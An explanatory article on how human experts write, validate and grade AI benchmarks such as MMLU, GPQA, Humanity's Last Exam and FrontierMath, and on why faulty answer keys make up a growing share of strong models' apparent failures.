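# How AI labs test models that outperform the experts who write the tests

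## What does a test of an AI model need from human experts?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and officials use those scores to judge what the model can do. For nearly every benchmark, human experts write the questions, supply the correct answers, and mark the replies when no program can. For years this worked because the experts knew more than the models. But large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in reply to text) are now so good at exam-style questions that when a model and an examiner disagree, the examiner may well be wrong.

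An item is one question or task in a benchmark. The answer key contains the answers that the benchmark treats as correct. For a programming task, the key is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. A grader, which may be a person, a program that compares formulas, or another language model, decides whether a reply agrees with the key. This works for closed-ended items, which have one checkable answer. An open-ended item, such as a request for a research plan, allows many replies of differing quality, so the grader uses a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points.

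### From the author's desk to a published score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the making of a widely used benchmark of 2,500 academic questions. A physicist who wants to contribute writes a question and its answer, which must be unambiguous and easy to verify but hard to find with a quick internet search. The question then goes to several leading models, and the organisers reject it if the models answer correctly. If the models fail, reviewers with graduate training comment on the question, and in a second round the organisers and expert reviewers decide whether to accept it. After release, the organisers asked the public to report mistakes.

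The experts have now finished their part. To score a model, a developer sends it the question, and the model works through it and gives a final answer. A grader, which for this benchmark is a language model with instructions for comparing answers, then marks the answer right or wrong. The published score is the percentage of questions the model got right, so the physicist's question can change it by 0.04 percentage points. The same model may answer differently on a second try, so many evaluators report mean@4, the average accuracy over four attempts. Some also report pass@4, the share of questions the model solves in at least one of the four.

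That percentage can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. People who quote a score usually mean generalized accuracy, and the questions the test writers chose then have to represent a whole discipline. There is no settled procedure for any of this yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance released for comment in early 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

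### Writing, validating and grading

Experts do three separate jobs here, and each job gives way at a different level of model ability.

An expert can write hard questions even for models that would beat her in an ordinary exam in her own field, because she can spend a week on one question or base it on a calculation that she has just finished and nobody else has seen. Her questions stop being useful once models can solve every problem that she can. Well before then, she may misjudge what a model will find hard. NIST used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that its estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. NIST leaves open whether this is because people and models struggle with different things or because the labels were poor guides even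 for people.

Validation probably fails sooner. A validator is a second expert who checks an item that someone else wrote. She often works in a neighbouring subfield and has less time than the author had. If she cannot solve the problem herself, she can only judge whether the answer looks reasonable, and readers of the finished benchmark cannot tell that her check was limited in this way. Suitable validators are also scarce. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, re-checked six physics benchmarks with a team of faculty and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale. They could review only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark, CritPt, because they lacked people in the right subfields. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on training language models, calls verifying the answer key the bottleneck for difficult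 benchmarks.

How long grading stays reliable as models improve depends on the type of question. Grading a closed-ended answer only requires checking whether it matches the answer key, so if the key is right, a clerk or a program can grade a model far more capable than the clerk. The errors in this kind of grading are mostly mechanical and can occur with a model of any ability. Lambert notes that a formatting mismatch alone can drop a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

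An open-ended reply is much harder to grade, because graders have to notice a hidden assumption in a fluent argument, or see the merit of an approach they would not have taken. They may start to miss such things while the model is still well below the best people in the field. Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee this skill. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method in which a panel of experts sets the standard and calibrates language models, which then grade alone. Candidates for the panel take a test of ambiguous cases, and preference goes to analysts, investigators and others whose colleagues routinely challenge their conclusions.

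The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, likewise recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This is sensible as long as the human judgements are more accurate than the automated scores.

### Item errors, grader errors and model errors

When a benchmark records a reply as wrong, the fault may lie with the item, the grader or the model. Suppose an item asks, "A clock takes 6 seconds to strike four. How long does it take to strike eight?" and the answer key gives 12 seconds. The correct answer is 14 seconds, because four strokes have three gaps of 2 seconds each, and eight strokes have seven. A model that replies "14" loses the point because of an item error, which is a fault in the question or its answer key.

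Once someone corrects the key to 14, the item is sound. If the model replies "fourteen seconds" and a program that searches for the digits marks it wrong, that is a grader error. Passing a wrong reply is also a grader error. If the model replies "12", it has made a model error, which is a wrong reply to a sound item. Ambiguities and missing assumptions count as item errors too. For example, the clock puzzle works only if the strokes take no time, and a strict validator would ask the author to say so.

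Ansari and colleagues report a grading error in PHYBench, a set of physics problems. In the problem, three identical balls rest on a smooth surface, touching one another, with a rope tied round them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball sits on top and pushes the three apart. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. The answer key gives (√6/18)P. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of that fraction by √6 gives √6P/18, the same quantity, about 0.136P. PHYBench's grading program scores a formula by how many edits separate it from the formula in the key. The program can award partial credit, but it gave this answer zero. A first-year student would have seen that the two formulas were equal. The fault lowers a model's score only when the model has solved the problem, so testing a weak model would have been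 unlikely to reveal it.

The repair depends on the kind of error. An item error requires an expert to correct or drop the question, while a grader error requires a better grading program and no change to the question. Only model errors count against the model, and in the Yale audit they made up a small minority of the replies that the benchmarks rejected.

Sorting the cases also requires experts, and they don't always agree. For four of the six benchmarks, two reviewers separately labelled 196 rejected replies and chose the same label for 140 of them, or 71%. A third reviewer settled the other 56. In 34 of those disputes, one reviewer blamed the item and the other blamed the grader. The reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases, about one in nine of the 196. Ansari and colleagues gave "item error" (they write "benchmark error") precedence over the other labels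 whenever the question or key was defective, so that label does not by itself mean that the model had the right answer.

### Expert baselines and saturation

A model's score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on the same items. The score of human experts is called the expert baseline, and researchers have computed it in different ways. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language-understanding benchmarks, lists the average over several judges, their majority vote, the agreement between annotators and, as a ceiling, the score of the researchers who made the dataset. The choice can determine whether a model scores above the baseline. If three judges each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no items right, and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A model that scores 85% is then above the average judge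 but below the majority vote.

It also matters who the experts were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers who publish an expert baseline to state how many people took part, how the developer recruited them, and their fields and qualifications. The standard also calls for an adequate sample, since a baseline from a handful of participants is noisy.

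A benchmark can still be useful after models pass the expert baseline, because two models can both beat the experts and still differ clearly from each other. It stops being informative at saturation, when scores are so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. That maximum is usually below 100%, because a model that answers every question correctly still loses points where the answer key is wrong. Lambert says scores on most benchmarks level off at 90–95%.

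*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce between equal models. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On a benchmark of 2,500 items with a best score of 92%, the index is 0.88 if the fifth-best score is 90% and 0.004 if it is 75%.

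By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied showed saturation. The exact count may not be reliable, because the formula replaces the number of items with its square root, so 2,500 items count as 50. With the full 2,500, the two-point gap in the example would count as a clear difference and the index would fall to about 0.002. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items across their benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same band of saturation.

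### What "outperforms the experts" can mean

The weakest claim is that a model beats the average expert on a benchmark's items. Supporting it requires a sound answer key and a fair expert baseline, and both have often been missing. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined "superhuman" scores and concluded that faults in the data, the measures and the human comparisons left them unsupported. It also concluded that the same faults prevented anyone from claiming that humans were still ahead. On a benchmark that spans dozens of subjects, any one expert mostly answers questions outside her own field, so a model can beat her overall but lose to her in the one area where people would consult her.

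A stronger claim is that the model beats the item's own author in the author's subfield. The evidence comes from items where the model and the answer key disagree and an independent specialist sides with the model. Ansari and colleagues give an example from Humanity's Last Exam about the angles between four stars as seen by two observers. The question asks for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The key gave −√2, which is impossible because neither quantity can be negative. GPT-5.6-Sol gave 2 − √2, and the reviewer agreed. But the reviewer also found that the author had derived the correct algebraic expression and made an arithmetic error in the last line, so the author did understand the problem. A count of such cases therefore partly measures how carefully authors check their work. A cleaner test would have authors answer new items from their own subfields under the same conditions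 as the model, with as much time as they had to write the original items.

A high score on closed-ended items is not evidence for the strongest claim about a model, that it does the expert's job better than the expert. The person who writes such an item has already done much of the job by finding a question that has an answer, deciding which effects to ignore, and stating the assumptions. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) describes scientific work as generating hypotheses, testing and refining them, and combining ideas across fields. A question with one short answer tests little of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats the assessment of professional-level work as a separate kind of evaluation, outside its guidance on automated tests. It also warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators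 to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

A model that does well on set problems can do much worse on open-ended research. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pairs olympiad problems with open-ended problems that resemble pieces of doctoral research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model of December 2025, scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research problems. Newer models have improved since, but the Yale team found a similar gap in 2026. Agents built on GPT models did not fully solve any of the several open problems in theoretical physics that the team gave them, although GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to 90% on most of the corrected benchmarks.

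Models sometimes beat experts at open-ended work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured one part of an AI researcher's job, which is deciding what experiments to run on a given problem and how to interpret the results. The study recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks, with at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the expert baseline. The same AI agent wrote the code for people and models, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. They also supplied the research problem, so the comparison leaves out the choice of what to work on.

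## Who has written the tests, and why did each group give way to the next?

Before 2020, people who made language benchmarks had little need for experts. GLUE (2018) and its harder successor SuperGLUE (2019) were collections of language-understanding tasks that most fluent readers could do. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) described the commonsense tests of the same period as covering "abilities that almost every child has". Models reached human-level scores on both GLUE and SuperGLUE within about a year of each benchmark's release. Benchmark makers then took harder questions from exam papers, later from PhD-level scientists, and then from specialists across academia and from research mathematicians. Each move restored the experts' lead over models for a while but left fewer people who could check the questions.

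### Students collect exam questions: MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues' benchmark, usually called MMLU, covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Every question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination, and questions written for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books. The students did not have to write any questions or, in principle, know the answers, because they could rely for the answer key on the teachers, publishers and exam boards who had set the questions for people.

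Hendrycks and colleagues reported that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, got 34.5% of the questions right. They estimated that experts would get 89.8%, but did not give the test to a group of experts. They based the estimate on the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile of each original exam (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made educated guesses where they could find no such number. The estimate therefore describes a composite person, who is a very good medical student on the medical questions and a very good law candidate on the legal ones. No real person has that combination of expertise, so a model that reaches 89.8% has probably already outscored every individual human on the test as a whole.

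In 2020 this was still far off. GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had then released, scored 43.9%. Its results ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, about what guessing would give. The best model in the paper, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9% after further training on other question-answering datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the test was "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost". By early 2025, however, the leading models scored above 90%, according to Phan and colleagues.

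Another weakness of MMLU was that its questions came from freely available web pages. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of web text, so some of the questions and answers may have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Students can assemble a large test cheaply from the internet, but anyone who wants questions that models have not seen has to pay somebody to write them.

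### PhD-level authors: GPQA

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in November 2023. People who held or were working towards PhDs wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert in the same field tried to answer each question and commented on it. The writer then revised the question, and a second expert tried the new version. Three skilled people from other fields also attempted each question, with unrestricted access to the web.

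The experts agreed with the answer key 65% of the time, which is low for people working in their own field. Part of the shortfall was carelessness, as some experts admitted to a clear mistake after seeing the question writer's explanation. Discounting those mistakes raised their accuracy to 74%. The remaining 26% includes both questions with a wrong or ambiguous key and sound questions that were too hard for that particular expert, and the accuracy figure alone cannot separate the two.

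The outsiders got 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour on the average question. Guessing would have earned them 25%, so general scientific ability and a search engine added only about nine percentage points. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to have hard questions checked by a capable person from a neighboring field. A real validator has an easier job because she usually has the author's solution to follow, but following it can also lead her to accept the author's mistake.

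GPQA is the only one of the four benchmarks here whose makers published a measured score for experts in the relevant field. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 39% at GPQA's release and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, against an expert baseline of 70%, which lies between Rein's two figures. The comparison is slightly inexact because developers now usually report results on GPQA-Diamond, a selection of 198 questions with a cleaner validation record. Still, a score of 92% means the model agrees with the answer key far more often than experts in the field did.

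The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil* quotes Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, as saying that the models are "really at the frontier of human abilities", with GPQA scores as an example. GPQA supports a narrower conclusion, because its questions had to be ones that other experts could answer in a sitting, which excludes most of what a working scientist finds hard. To separate strong models again, benchmark makers needed question writers who had rarer knowledge or would spend much longer on each question.

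### A thousand specialists: Humanity's Last Exam

Hendrycks says Elon Musk helped prompt Humanity's Last Exam by calling MMLU's questions "undergrad level". Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, organised the new test with Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. GPQA had covered only three sciences, but the organisers invited questions on more than a hundred subjects, including classical ballet, chess and marine biology.

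Phan and colleagues count nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The contributors competed for $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Co-authorship probably appealed to many academics more than the prize money, since most accepted questions won none.

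The submission system first put each contributor's question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were leading models of 2024, and put text-only questions to two more versions of o1. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with the contributor's. A question that called for an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. A rule of this kind is a failure filter, meaning that a question is eligible only if current models get it wrong. The filter also lets through questions whose answer keys are wrong, because a model that answers correctly is marked as failing.

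When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question so that it would pass the filter, for example by altering the number of answer choices. The system logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly, and these went on to human reviewers. The public benchmark contains 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep a further set private to detect models that have merely learned the public ones.

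Reviewers chose questions from their own domains. In the first of two rounds, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author make it precise and closed-ended. Questions that did well went on to a second round for further selection. Reviewers did not have to solve the questions in either round. Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify the full solution if this would take more than five minutes, and asked them to focus on whether the question met the guidelines.

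Five minutes is short for checking a question at the limit of human knowledge, but the organisers had few alternatives. With one to three reviews each, 13,000 questions need 13,000 to 39,000 reviews. At half an hour per review, that would have taken 6,500 to 19,500 hours of graduate-level work, and half an hour is still too short for many of the questions. Opening the test to everyone gave the organisers a breadth that no small team could have supplied, but also far more questions than they could properly check. After release, they offered rewards for reports of major errors, recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a web search answered easily.

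At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. A newer model, o3-mini, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are very low partly because of the filter. The organisers had used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 to select the questions, and had thrown out nearly everything those models could answer. o1's 8.0% came mostly from questions it had failed during selection but solved on a second try, because a model's replies vary between attempts. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

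The launch scores also do not show how far the models were behind people, because Phan and colleagues publish no expert baseline. Such a baseline would be hard to define, since no single specialist covers more than a few of the subjects, and a panel with one specialist for each topic would consist largely of the people who wrote the questions. The organisers did not expect the scores to stay low. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and planned a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approached the ceiling of the original.

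### Research mathematicians: FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath in November 2024, slightly before Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath covers only mathematics, but in more depth. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, describe hundreds of original problems by more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, question-writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one problem.

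The format addresses two weaknesses of earlier tests. Every problem must be new and unpublished, so that no model can have read the answer. Each answer must be a large number or a complicated mathematical object that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. A program must also be able to check it, so very hard problems can be graded without a mathematician. This restricts the test to mathematics that ends in such an answer, while much of a research mathematician's work consists of proofs. A model can sometimes find the right number without a proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes this criticism of answer-based mathematics tests in general, arguing that a correct answer may come from memorised patterns or shortcuts instead of sound reasoning.

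Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch then had a random sample reviewed a second time, and about one problem in 20 still needed correction. This procedure is more demanding than the five-minute rule, and it was practical because Epoch had hundreds of problems to check instead of 13,000.

Epoch also showed some of the problems to Fields medallists, whose comments help show who could act as a validator. Timothy Gowers said that the ones he saw were not really in his area and that he had "no idea how to solve" them. Terence Tao thought that, without a true expert in the area, the best near-term hope was someone like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with an AI model and algebra software. Both were talking about solving the problems, which is harder than checking a solution. But if Gowers doesn't know how to solve them,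 a typical mathematics professor from another area is unlikely to notice a subtle gap in a solution.

At launch, none of the six models that Epoch tried solved more than 2% of the problems. *Stress-Testing* reports that by September 2025, GPT-5 led with 24.83%. By then Epoch had added Tier 4, 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers designed as short research projects. Epoch suggested that some of these might remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

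*AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports Epoch's test of Google's system of that name on this tier. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves so the developers never saw them. Epoch left out two problems that were already public, and the system solved 23 of the remaining 48 (48%). This was the highest score on the tier when the paper appeared in May 2026, but it is not directly comparable with earlier scores because, unlike most systems Epoch tests, this one had no limit on how much computation it could use.

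| Benchmark | Who supplied the questions | Who checked them | Questions | Experts' score | Best model at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | Students, from existing exams | Mainly the original exam setters | 15,908 | 89.8% (an estimate) | 48.9% |
| GPQA (2023) | PhD-level scientists | Two experts and three outsiders per question | 448 | 65%, or 74% without admitted slips | 39% |
| FrontierMath (2024) | Over 60 mathematicians | Other mathematicians | Hundreds | None at launch | Under 2% |
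| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Nearly 1,000 specialists | Graduate-level reviewers, then organisers | 2,500 | None | 8.0% (13.4% on text-only questions) |

Evidence of how well human experts do on the tests has become weaker as the tests have become harder. MMLU had an estimate of expert performance and GPQA had a measurement, but Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath came out with neither. It was therefore easy to misread a low model score on either of the later two as a gap between models and experts, although the score only measured agreement with an answer key.

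### Who pays the experts, and how much?

The students who assembled MMLU could use material that other people had already paid for, but later benchmarks needed a budget. The prize fund of Humanity's Last Exam works out to $200 per question in the public set. That is very little for original work by a specialist, so co-authorship had to make up the difference. Offering co-authorship probably works only once or twice, because a researcher who has already been one of a thousand co-authors on a famous paper has less reason to do it again.

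AI companies have also recruited question writers directly. On its forum for outside experts, OpenAI describes projects that need questions that contributors could not find elsewhere and that GPT-4 would be expected to fail. OpenAI uses these questions both to train and to evaluate models. It calls the pay "more than competitive in the industry" and offers forum membership to people who complete part of a project. The same person may therefore write both test questions and training material, and the training material helps make later test questions too easy.

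Contractors now handle much of the recruitment. According to a December 2025 TIME article, OpenAI relies on firms such as Mercor and Surge AI to find experts at academic institutions to write benchmark questions and the criteria for marking them. Each of the two companies is valued at more than $10 billion. Investors evidently expect demand for expert labour to last, although a valuation reflects the whole business, including training data, and doesn't measure what individual experts earn. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, also appeals to scientific ambition. He told TIME that people who want to see the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers) proved in their lifetime should help train an AI that could solve it or collaborate on it.

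A developer that pays for a benchmark can end up owning the test used to evaluate its own models. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions and owns them. Besiroglu and colleagues say in their conflict-of-interest statement that OpenAI has access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 randomly selected solutions that Epoch withheld. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, recounts the controversy when this arrangement became known after OpenAI had published a FrontierMath result for its o3 model. Epoch and OpenAI responded that a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems.

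Outsiders can't verify a verbal agreement. The 50 withheld solutions are a better safeguard, because a model that had trained on the other solutions should do noticeably worse on these problems. The safeguard is imperfect, since 50 problems give an imprecise comparison and OpenAI may still see the questions. But without OpenAI's money, the benchmark might not exist. Few buyers other than AI developers have a strong reason to commission hundreds of research-level problems, and developers also most need independent results.

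### Why the ladder runs out

If a benchmark is too easy, its makers can recruit more specialised question writers, but only until they run out of such people. Miles Wang, the OpenAI researcher who led the work on the FrontierScience benchmark, told TIME that "we're hitting the edge of what we can reliably evaluate as a layperson". He said that finding very specialised experts becomes slow and expensive. TIME adds that when a question's author is one of a few world experts on its topic, it is hard to find a third party who can judge how difficult the question is.

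TIME's remark is about difficulty, but the shortage must also affect correctness, which is harder to judge. In a subfield with six active researchers, the few who could check an answer may include the question writer's former supervisor, a student and two collaborators. They are likely to share the writer's conventions and assumptions. The benchmark maker can record that a second expert approved the question, but that approval will be less independent than it looks.

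Some test questions have answers that only their writer knows. Humanity's Last Exam deliberately includes questions based on contributors' own experiments, because its organisers wanted to test more than a model could find online. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that outside reviewers often struggle to confirm these answers from the literature. The best way to make a question hard for a model that has read almost everything is to ask about something nobody has written down, but then reviewers can't look up the answer either.

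Experts' time may be a tighter limit than their number. TIME magazine asked Tom Ashton-Key, a doctoral researcher in plasma physics at Imperial College London, about a FrontierScience question on waves in plasma. He had done a similar analysis that year, and getting the mathematics right had taken him about three weeks. Someone checking such a question independently would have to repeat much of that work. For three 40-hour weeks, the $5,000 top prize from Humanity's Last Exam would come to about $42 an hour, and the $500 prize to about $4. A rich company can pay much more, but the people it wants usually have jobs and research of their own, and three weeks is a lot to take from either to confirm one number.

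Benchmark makers can respond by asking fewer questions and checking each one carefully, as Epoch did with Tier 4. This seems the better choice when the answer keys are in doubt, but small tests are imprecise. On a test of 50 questions, each question is worth two percentage points. A model with a true success rate of 50% will often score between 40% and 60% by chance, so the test can distinguish two good models only if they differ a great deal. FrontierScience, which has 60 research questions, has the same problem.

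The wider research community sometimes supplies the missing validators. In October 2025, senior people at OpenAI, including Weil, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved mathematical problems. Mathematicians quickly pointed out that the solutions already existed in old papers, and Weil and his colleagues deleted their posts, The Decoder reports. Spotting the mistake required knowledge of the literature on those particular problems.

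That correction was fast because the claims were public and anyone who knew better could speak up. Most FrontierMath problems are private because published problems soon end up in training data. Their makers therefore have to rely on the reviewers they managed to hire, and can't draw on an outside specialist who would recognise an error immediately.

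## Why do faulty items collect among the questions that models fail?

Some faulty items get past even careful reviewers. They do little harm while models are weak, because a weak model fails most hard questions anyway. As models improve, they solve more of the sound items, but a correct answer is still marked wrong if the item's answer key is wrong. Faulty items therefore make up a growing share of the apparent failures, even if the number of faulty items stays the same.

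### How fast the share grows

Let e be the share of faulty items in a benchmark and a the model's accuracy on the sound ones. Assume for now that the model never matches a faulty key. It then loses all the faulty items, which are a fraction e of the benchmark, and its own mistakes cost it a further fraction (1 − e)(1 − a). The share of its apparent failures that faulty items cause is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

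The table applies this to a benchmark of 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty, so that e is 5%.

| Accuracy on sound items | Sound items failed | Faulty items failed | Score | Share of failures due to faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 50 | 57% | 12% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 76% | 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 90% | 51% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 94% | 84% |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 95% | 100% |

Faulty items cause half of the failures once the model's own error rate is about the same as the benchmark's. If the model improves further, people who read its failures to learn what it can't do will mostly find mistakes in the benchmark. The score also becomes a poor guide to progress. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty, and a model improves from 95% to 99% on the sound ones. It now makes one-fifth as many real mistakes, but its score rises by only about four points and can never exceed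 95%.

Faulty items account for a small share of a model's wrong answers when the answer key has few errors or the model is weak. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of language models in Korean, classified 5,808 wrong answers and traced 342 of them, about 6%, to faulty questions. A benchmark with 1% faulty items and a model that solves 84% of the sound ones would produce the same figure.

The formula also suggests where to look for faulty items. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had experts check a random sample of questions and a separate sample of questions that at least one of two strong models had missed. They reasoned that when the answer key is wrong, a strong model is likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

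### What the failure filter does to a benchmark

A failure filter concentrates faulty items in a benchmark from the start. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 candidate items, 50 of them faulty, and the filter model solves 80% of the sound ones. The filter discards those 760 items and keeps the 190 sound items that the model failed, along with all 50 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%.

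A stricter filter raises the share of faulty items. If several models together solve 95% of the sound candidates, about 48 sound items survive alongside the 50 faulty ones, so about half of the benchmark is faulty. Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter.

Human review after the filter can lower the share of faulty items again, but to get back to the original 5% in the first example, reviewers would have to find 40 of the 50 faulty items without rejecting any sound ones. If they find half, the benchmark still has 25 faulty items among 215, or about 12%.

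The share of faulty candidates, e, may also exceed 5% before any filter is applied. Authors make more mistakes in long calculations than in short ones, and validators catch a smaller share of them, so e is probably higher in a benchmark of very hard questions.

For the same reason, the items on which models score lowest aren't necessarily the most revealing. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a screen for such items. One of its tests checks whether reordering the model's answers, flipping a sign or changing the units produces the reference values. If it does, the fault may lie in how the benchmark aligns the answers with those values. Only three problems passed the whole screen and counted as evidence of a limit on the models' ability.

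### When a model matches a wrong key

The assumption that a model never matches a faulty key is too strong. If the model matches a fraction m of the faulty keys, the share of failures due to faulty items becomes

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

With 5% faulty items, 95% accuracy on sound ones and m at 25%, the share falls from 51% to 44%.

On a multiple-choice item, a model that guesses among four options matches the answer key a quarter of the time, even if the key is wrong. A model that knows the true answer will not pick the key's wrong answer, so lucky guesses on faulty items help weak models more than strong ones. Such guesses hardly matter on items that call for an exact number or formula.

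A model can also match a wrong answer key, either by making the same mistake as the question's author or by guessing what the author meant. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. The problem states that there are 14 bags with the same number of cookies in each, and 28 cookies in all. It then asks for the number of bags, and the answer key lists 2. The author presumably meant to ask for the number of cookies per bag. A model that guesses this and answers 2 is marked correct, although the answer to the question as written is 14.

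Many attempts can share the same mistake, even on technical problems. In the environmental science study, 16 model configurations each attempted every problem three times. On one of the three problems that passed the screen, 27 of the 48 attempts gave the same wrong value, and on another, 21 attempts dropped the same term. If a problem's author had made the same mistake, about half of the attempts would have matched the faulty answer key.

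A model may also match a wrong answer key because it memorised the answer in training, a form of contamination. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) reappear in later benchmarks that reuse their items. A model that has memorised one wrong answer could therefore gain points on several tests.

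The counts that Vendrow and colleagues published allow an estimate of how often models match faulty keys. They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to leading models of January 2025, and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the key of one more. If the models had never matched a faulty key, these 27 questions would have caused about 84% of the average model's failures. They actually caused 48%, because the average model failed only about five of them. On SVAMP, the models matched the key on about half of the 30 faulty questions, and faulty questions caused 77% of failures. Many of the questions were ambiguous, so the models may have chosen the reading the author intended. They may also have seen the published answers, and the counts don't show how much each explanation contributed.

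When a model's answer matches a wrong key, it is marked correct, so anyone who inspects only the failures will miss the faulty item. For this reason, Vendrow and colleagues describe their counts of faulty questions as a lower bound. These matches can also push a score above the supposed maximum. If 5% of the items are faulty, that maximum is 95%, and a model that scores 97% must have matched at least two-fifths of the wrong keys.

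Some failures are the models' own mistakes, however. After the corrections, the average model still made about five mistakes on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions. One Claude model correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded that whole number up to 738. Dismissing the last few per cent of failures on a saturated benchmark as noise would mean missing errors like this.

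### A test of failure filters on photographs

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect of failure filters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. ImageNet suits this because people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images in two separate projects. According to the relabelling that Guo uses as his main standard, 11.1% of the original labels name something that isn't in the picture. He ran 103 image classifiers (programs that choose a label for a picture) and counted the wrong labels among the images that different groups of them failed.

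| Filter | Images that survive | Survivors with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11% |
| One classifier fails | 24% | 28% |
| Four classifiers fail | 11% | 41% |
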